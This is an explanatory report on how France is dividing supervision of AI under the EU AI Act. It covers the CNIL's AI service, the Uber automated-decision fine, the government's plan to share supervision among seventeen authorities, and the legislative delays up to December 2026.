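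The CNIL gave the service four main tasks: to help the CNIL, professionals and the public understand AI systems, to build expertise in finding and preventing risks to privacy, to prepare for the AI Act, and to develop contacts with universities, start-ups and other companies. Its engineers would also help the CNIL's legal advisers draft guidance and answer the government's questions, and help its investigators when a complaint involved an AI system.

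The Conseil d'État's study may have helped bring about the CNIL's AI service, but the CNIL had enough reasons of its own to create it. The CNIL said only that the change "notably echoes" the study. It presented the service as a continuation of its own work, with some justification. It had published a guide for organisations to assess their AI systems in April 2022, months before the study appeared, and had already given an opinion on the tax administration's program for targeting fraud. In 2026, Denis described the service as a way of anticipating the AI Act.

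In its announcement, the CNIL recalled the recommendation that it become "one of the national supervisory authorities". This wording was more modest than the Conseil d'État's plan for a single lead authority, although the CNIL also mentioned the job of coordinating the others. It added that the service met a present need, whatever Parliament later decided. The service gave the CNIL no new powers, and the campaign for a formal role continued separately.

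### Guidance on AI and the GDPR

The service started with training data. Companies and public bodies had been asking the CNIL whether they could lawfully build the databases from which AI systems learn, and the CNIL promised them practical answers. The programme covered data from any source, including data brokers and the open web, and every stage of development before deployment. It left questions about finished models for later, including what happens when a developer shares a model trained on personal data.

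By then ChatGPT had made generative AI a public issue. In May 2023 the CNIL published an action plan for AI that respects privacy, with a particular focus on generative systems. It then consulted the public on its draft recommendations, and in 2025 it published a further series of recommendations for designers and developers, which it later translated into English.

The CNIL's more recent work deals with the models themselves. A model can sometimes reproduce personal details from its training data, in which case whoever holds the model may have obligations under the GDPR. The CNIL is helping to build PANAME, a software library for checking whether a model processes personal data, together with the state's cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria and PEReN, a government team of digital experts. It has also released a tool for tracing the origins of open-source models. These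 tools could be more useful to a small public body than another guideline, because they help it find out whether it has a problem.

The Conseil d'État had suggested that data protection officers take on AI inside public bodies. Many seem to have begun already. In a 2025 survey by the CNIL, the labour ministry and the officers' professional association, about 60% said they were often involved in AI projects. Officers also reported a strong need for technical and legal training, much of which the CNIL would have to provide.

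By May 2026 the AI service had six people, one more than at its creation, and Denis wrote that it would need reinforcing. Those six are about 2% of the CNIL's staff. Others at the CNIL also work on AI, but this is still far less than the investment the Conseil d'État had demanded. Denis also expected the AI Act to change how the CNIL works. The CNIL is used to examining what an organisation does with people's data, and under the Act it would have to monitor a market in products. The government's 2025 plan would give it much of that work.

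### The Uber decision

The CNIL can already act against some harmful uses of software without the AI Act, though not always alone. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, filed a collective complaint with it for more than 170 Uber drivers. Among other things, the drivers objected that Uber's software had cut off their accounts automatically. On 24 August 2026 the CNIL announced that the Dutch data protection authority, working with the CNIL, had fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about individual drivers.

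Uber's software suspended drivers when it detected signs of fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and it could permanently close their accounts if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were cut off. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions of this kind and had not told drivers enough about them. The events took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since stopped the practice. It has appealed, and there is no final ruling.

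The Dutch authority made the decision because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Under the GDPR, one national authority leads on a case that affects several countries, and the others can object to its draft decision. If enough of them agree, they can force it to change the decision, which Denis said had happened nine times. The CNIL received the complaint and worked on the case but did not impose the fine. It would lead a case against a French benefits agency or a company based in France.

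The GDPR's ban on decisions made without a person applies whether or not the software counts as AI. In the Uber case, a simple rule that closed every account below a certain rating would have raised the same problem. The CNIL therefore needs no agreed definition of AI, and no new mandate, to pursue an employer or a public body that lets a program decide alone.

But six years passed between the complaint and the fine, and drivers lost work in the meantime. The GDPR did not require Uber to have the software's accuracy certified before using it. If Uber had employed people to review each suspension properly, the ban on automated decisions would not have applied, even if the software was bad at recognising fraud, though the drivers could still have complained about inaccurate data or unfair treatment. The CNIL would need the AI Act to check in advance whether such a system is accurate, suitably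 trained and open to human control.

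## Other actors' positions and the government's plan to share supervision

The CNIL argued for powers under the AI Act, though more cautiously than the Conseil d'État had on its behalf. On 11 September 2023 its president addressed MPs studying AI and personal data for the law committee. In her opening statement (Denis, 2023, *Audition devant la Commission des lois de l’Assemblée nationale*), she repeated the study's argument that regulating AI is closely tied to regulating data. She concluded that the CNIL should have "an important role" but did not ask for it to lead the whole system.

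Denis described AI as the latest generation of programs for processing data, which the CNIL has regulated since 1978. To audit a chatbot, she said, the CNIL would first check whether the interface tells users what happens to the text they type, and whether they can object to its reuse. It would then examine the training database, where people should be able to see, correct or delete information about themselves. The model itself is the hardest part because, according to Denis, nobody could correct a fact inside it without retraining it completely, so the regulator would have to accept substitutes, such as an extra module that corrects the errors.

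This is good evidence that the CNIL needs engineers who understand AI models, whatever happens to the AI Act, but weaker evidence that it should supervise all AI, because every check she described concerns personal data.

She also mentioned that the European Parliament wanted to make CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU rules, depend on compliance with data protection law. The final Act only requires the provider of a high-risk system that processes personal data to state in the declaration of conformity that the system complies with the GDPR. Even an AI regulator with no knowledge of data protection would therefore come across the subject.

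Other data protection authorities asked for more than Denis did. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for national data protection authorities to become the supervisory authorities under the draft AI Act. In July 2024 the Board also recommended them as market surveillance authorities for many high-risk systems. These bodies had relevant experience, but they were also asking for a larger role for themselves and their members.

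### Reactions to the study and later proposals

Few people seem to have responded publicly to the proposal itself. Apart from the CNIL's announcement of its AI service and short news items, the response included a discussion on the forum of Technopolice, a campaign against police surveillance technology. In *rapport Conseil d'Etat sur l'intelligence artificielle*, raphhart shared the study and noted its enthusiasm for AI, including for security. One reply complained of an "almost mystical" belief in safeguards. Another argued that the promised checks had already failed to limit street cameras.

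None of the forum posts discussed the CNIL's new role, and there are too few of them to represent digital rights groups in general. The critics who wrote them thought safeguards made it easier to introduce systems that the state should not use at all, an objection that would apply whichever body was the regulator. The Conseil d'État, by contrast, thought good safeguards could make controversial systems acceptable.

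Later reports dealt with the wider question of who should regulate digital technology. In a March 2023 report to the economy minister, *Gouvernance et coordination des instances nationales de régulation du numérique*, the senior state engineers De Mercey and Ravier (2023) proposed a permanent network in which existing regulators would exchange views and issue joint opinions. They took the idea from another 2022 Conseil d'État study, on social networks. Everyone they interviewed welcomed it, although the independent authorities wanted to be sure they would stay independent.

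Their network was a forum of equals, whereas the Conseil d'État wanted the CNIL to lead a network for AI. They also suggested that an organisation could report a difficulty caused by two laws that different authorities enforce, and the regulators would have to consider it together. This procedure would have suited the benefits agency caught between two regulators.

De Mercey and Ravier had no mandate to propose new authorities, but they criticised the habit of giving each new task to whichever existing body was closest to it or had the most political weight. They thought this method had reached its limits. Their criticism applies to the CNIL proposal, and even more to the plan the government later adopted.

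In January 2024 the CSNP, a parliamentary commission on digital and postal affairs, recommended "an independent authority in charge of artificial intelligence". It is unclear whether this meant a new body. The CSNP's *Avis n° 2024-01 du 17 janvier 2024* (2024) describes two options. An independent authority could coordinate supervision, as the media regulator Arcom was to do under a bill on the internet, or France could create an authority specifically for AI. The main supporters of the second option feared the CNIL would have too large a role.

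The French verb in the recommendation, *instituer*, suggests creating something, but the CSNP did not say that it had chosen the second option. Since the CNIL is already an independent authority, the recommendation could be compatible with the Conseil d'État's proposal. It is harder to reconcile with leaving coordination to a ministry.

Two reports in early 2024 were closer to the study's position. The MPs who had heard Denis recommended turning the CNIL into a high authority for data protection and generative AI. The government's AI commission, reporting in March, wanted to give the CNIL an explicit duty to support innovation, more resources and a board with a different mix of members. The Conseil d'État had requested much the same reform, though the commission mainly wanted to give AI developers easier access to data.

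### The rules on authorities in the final Act

By then the EU had dropped the requirement for one national supervisory authority. Each state now needs only a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. A state with several market surveillance authorities must make one of them the single point of contact. Both kinds of authority must act independently and impartially and have adequate staff and money, but a ministry department can still qualify. France could therefore still have appointed a lead regulator, but it no longer had to.

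The Act also gave some supervision to the European Commission, whose AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots (European Commission, 2024). The draft that the Conseil d'État studied had largely left these models out. A French regulator can still act on many products built with them, but the CNIL could not have become the main supervisor of the models themselves.

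The final Act is stricter than the draft about who supervises some sensitive uses of AI. The stricter rule covers high-risk systems in policing, migration and border control, the administration of justice and democratic processes, as well as biometric systems used for those purposes. A state must assign their supervision either to its data protection authority or to another authority that meets the independence conditions EU law sets for supervising police data. The draft would have let some existing supervisors of the police and immigration services do this work without meeting those conditions. In France, the rule made the CNIL the obvious candidate because it already oversees police files.

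Market surveillance must not interfere with judges acting in their judicial role, and the GDPR contains a similar exception. The CNIL could check software that a law firm or mediation service uses, but it could not supervise how a court decides its cases.

### The government's plan of September 2025

On 9 September 2025, five weeks after the EU's deadline for naming authorities, the economy ministry's directorate-general for enterprises (DGE) published a plan for sharing supervision among seventeen authorities. *EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis on the website AI-Regulation.com, counts 15 uses of AI for the CNIL, 14 for the DGCCRF, 7 for Arcom and between one and three for most of the others. Authorities often share a use, so the counts overlap. They are also a poor measure of workload, since recruitment software counts as part of one use, as does the software in toys.

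Under the government's plan, the CNIL would supervise most of the AI systems that make decisions about people, including those used in recruitment, schools, public benefits, policing and border control. It would also enforce the bans on predicting crimes by profiling individuals, on building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately, and on inferring emotions at work or school. It would share enforcement of the ban on social scoring with the DGCCRF.

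The DGCCRF and Arcom would together enforce most transparency rules, such as those requiring that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot or watching a deepfake. They would also oversee systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Product regulators would oversee AI in the products they already regulate, and the banking and insurance supervisor would do the same for AI in financial services.

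Under the government's plan, the CNIL would supervise all or part of seven of the eight areas of high-risk use that the Conseil d'État listed in its 2022 study. The eighth, critical infrastructure, would go to senior security officials in the economy and ecological transition ministries. The government thus accepted much of the study's argument about personal data, but not its conclusion that the CNIL should head the system.

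| Function | The study's model | The 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Overall coordination | CNIL | DGE for strategy, DGCCRF for operations |
| Contact point for Brussels | CNIL | DGCCRF |
| Seat on the European AI board | CNIL | DGE |
| Most AI that makes decisions about people | CNIL, with help from sector regulators | CNIL, with some uses shared or given to others |
| AI in regulated products | Existing product regulators | Existing product regulators |
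| Critical infrastructure | Sector regulators under the CNIL | Security officials in two ministries |
| Technical expertise | A much larger CNIL and sector regulators | Each authority, with support from two state technical agencies |
| Penalties | The CNIL decides, sometimes on a sector regulator's proposal | Left open |

Under the plan, the CNIL would apply both laws to the benefits agency that wants to test its fraud program for bias, which is almost what the Conseil d'État intended. The water company would deal with a ministry instead, which seems reasonable because its program uses no personal data.

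Shared supervision would leave some organisations worse off than a single regulator would. If a company sold the same marking software to a secondary school and an adult training centre, the CNIL would supervise the first use and the DGCCRF the second. The banking supervisor would oversee a bank's credit-scoring program under the AI Act, and the CNIL would oversee it under the GDPR, so the two could still disagree about testing it on personal data. Under the study's model, the CNIL would at least have coordinated the banking supervisor's work on AI.

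### Coordination without a lead regulator

The ministry's coordinators would have less authority than the Conseil d'État wanted for the CNIL. The DGE can organise meetings and represent France, but it can't order an independent authority to change its interpretation of the law. If the DGCCRF, which would be the operational coordinator, disagreed with the CNIL about whether a loyalty program was illegal social scoring, the two would have to negotiate or wait for a court to rule.

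France would also lose the advantage of having one institution on both European boards. The CNIL would stay on the data protection board, and the DGE would represent the state on the AI board. *EU AI Act Implementation* adds that the DGCCRF would represent the French market surveillance authorities in a subgroup of the AI board. The CNIL would supervise more uses than any other authority but would rely on the ministry to present its views to the AI board.

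The DGE's job is to support business, so it may give more weight to innovation than the CNIL would. This is less of a concern because the DGE would not itself inspect companies. The Conseil d'État had also wanted more weight for innovation, but through debate on the CNIL's own board. The 2025 plan would move that debate to meetings between departments and authorities, where it would be harder to see who had made the decision.

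The plan addresses the shortage of experts that worried the Conseil d'État. ANSSI, the state's cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, the government's team of digital experts, would support all the surveillance authorities. *EU AI Act Implementation* argues that this would help authorities with small budgets or difficulty recruiting. Sharing experts is sensible, given how small the CNIL's own AI service is.

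However, seventeen authorities could easily ask for help at the same time, so their requests would need an order of priority. De Mercey and Ravier had already suggested giving PEReN priority rules and more economists and lawyers, and had stressed that it must remain neutral. Neutrality would matter most when PEReN helped the CNIL examine a government program, since the government employs PEReN's staff.

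The law firm Goodwin (2025) called the plan pragmatic but thought it would succeed only if the authorities acquired AI skills quickly and coordinated well. *EU AI Act Implementation* found it complex but noted that France would create no new authority and most companies would keep their usual regulator. This benefits a lift manufacturer more than a software company whose product has many uses, since each new customer may bring the software company another regulator.

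The Conseil d'État would be one of the seventeen. With the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, and the Cour des comptes, the state audit court, it would supervise high-risk AI that courts put into service or use. The CNIL would supervise the other systems in this area. Giving this work to the courts protects judges from outside pressure, but it also creates a conflict. If an administrative tribunal used a program to help assess evidence and a litigant complained that it was biased, the Conseil d'État might supervise the program and later hear an appeal in the same case, so it would need to keep the two roles clearly separate.

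### The legal position in December 2026

The plan has no legal force until Parliament approves it. The government intended to name the authorities in a November 2025 bill that adapted French law to many EU rules, but it removed those clauses before sending the bill to Parliament. *EU AI Act Implementation* cites a report by the news service Contexte that France, under pressure from deadlines for transposing EU law, was putting off the rest of its AI regulation.

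Even without the AI clauses, the bill moved slowly. Senators adopted 135 amendments to it in committee (Sénat, 2026). The Senate then passed it at first reading, but Parliament had not adopted it by early December 2026.

On 25 November 2026 the economy minister presented another bill of the same kind to the cabinet (Élysée, *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026*, 2026). This one does deal with the AI Act. ActuEL Direction juridique's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain*, published on 3 December, describes 52 articles ranging from foreign investment to environmental crime, and calls the bill's future uncertain. By then France was sixteen months past the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025 and had no law to put the seventeen-authority plan into effect.

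The AI Act binds companies directly, even though France is late in implementing it. Its bans have applied since February 2025. Wery (2026) explains in *Intelligence artificielle* that some transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. But without a French law on powers and penalties, the authorities can't enforce these rules as the Act intends. The CNIL can still use the GDPR against a company that collects images of faces from the internet, and the DGCCRF can use consumer law against a deceptive chatbot. France also has to decide how far public bodies can be fined under the Act, which matters for the government software that was the Conseil d'État's main subject.

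The delay has done less harm than it might have, because the EU has postponed some of the most demanding rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of high-risk systems more time, with final dates of December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing and August 2028 for regulated products. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and consultations had shown that several countries besides France were slow to name their authorities.

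The EU institutions agreed on the changes in May 2026 (Wery, 2026) and then adopted an amending regulation. Under its recitals, the Commission and national authorities should avoid overlapping supervision (Council of the EU, 2026). The seventeen French authorities will find that difficult where several of them supervise the same use of AI. The postponement gives them time to agree on how to divide the work, but it doesn't help with the bans and transparency rules that already apply.

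### Ariane, the state's new digital authority

In November 2026 the government created Ariane (Autorité de référence de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique de l'État) to replace Dinum, the department that coordinated digital policy across ministries. Despite its name, Ariane is not the regulator that the AI Act requires. Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems* reports that it will guide how public institutions use AI and digital systems, and improve the services they share.

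Ariane's work is closer to a central IT department's than to the CNIL's. It might advise a ministry on which AI system to adopt or help several ministries share one, but a claimant harmed by a benefits program would still take a data protection complaint to the CNIL. Ariane's predecessor was not among the seventeen authorities in the 2025 plan. The government could set up Ariane by decree because it was reorganising its own administration, but giving regulators the power to inspect and punish others under the AI Act requires a law.
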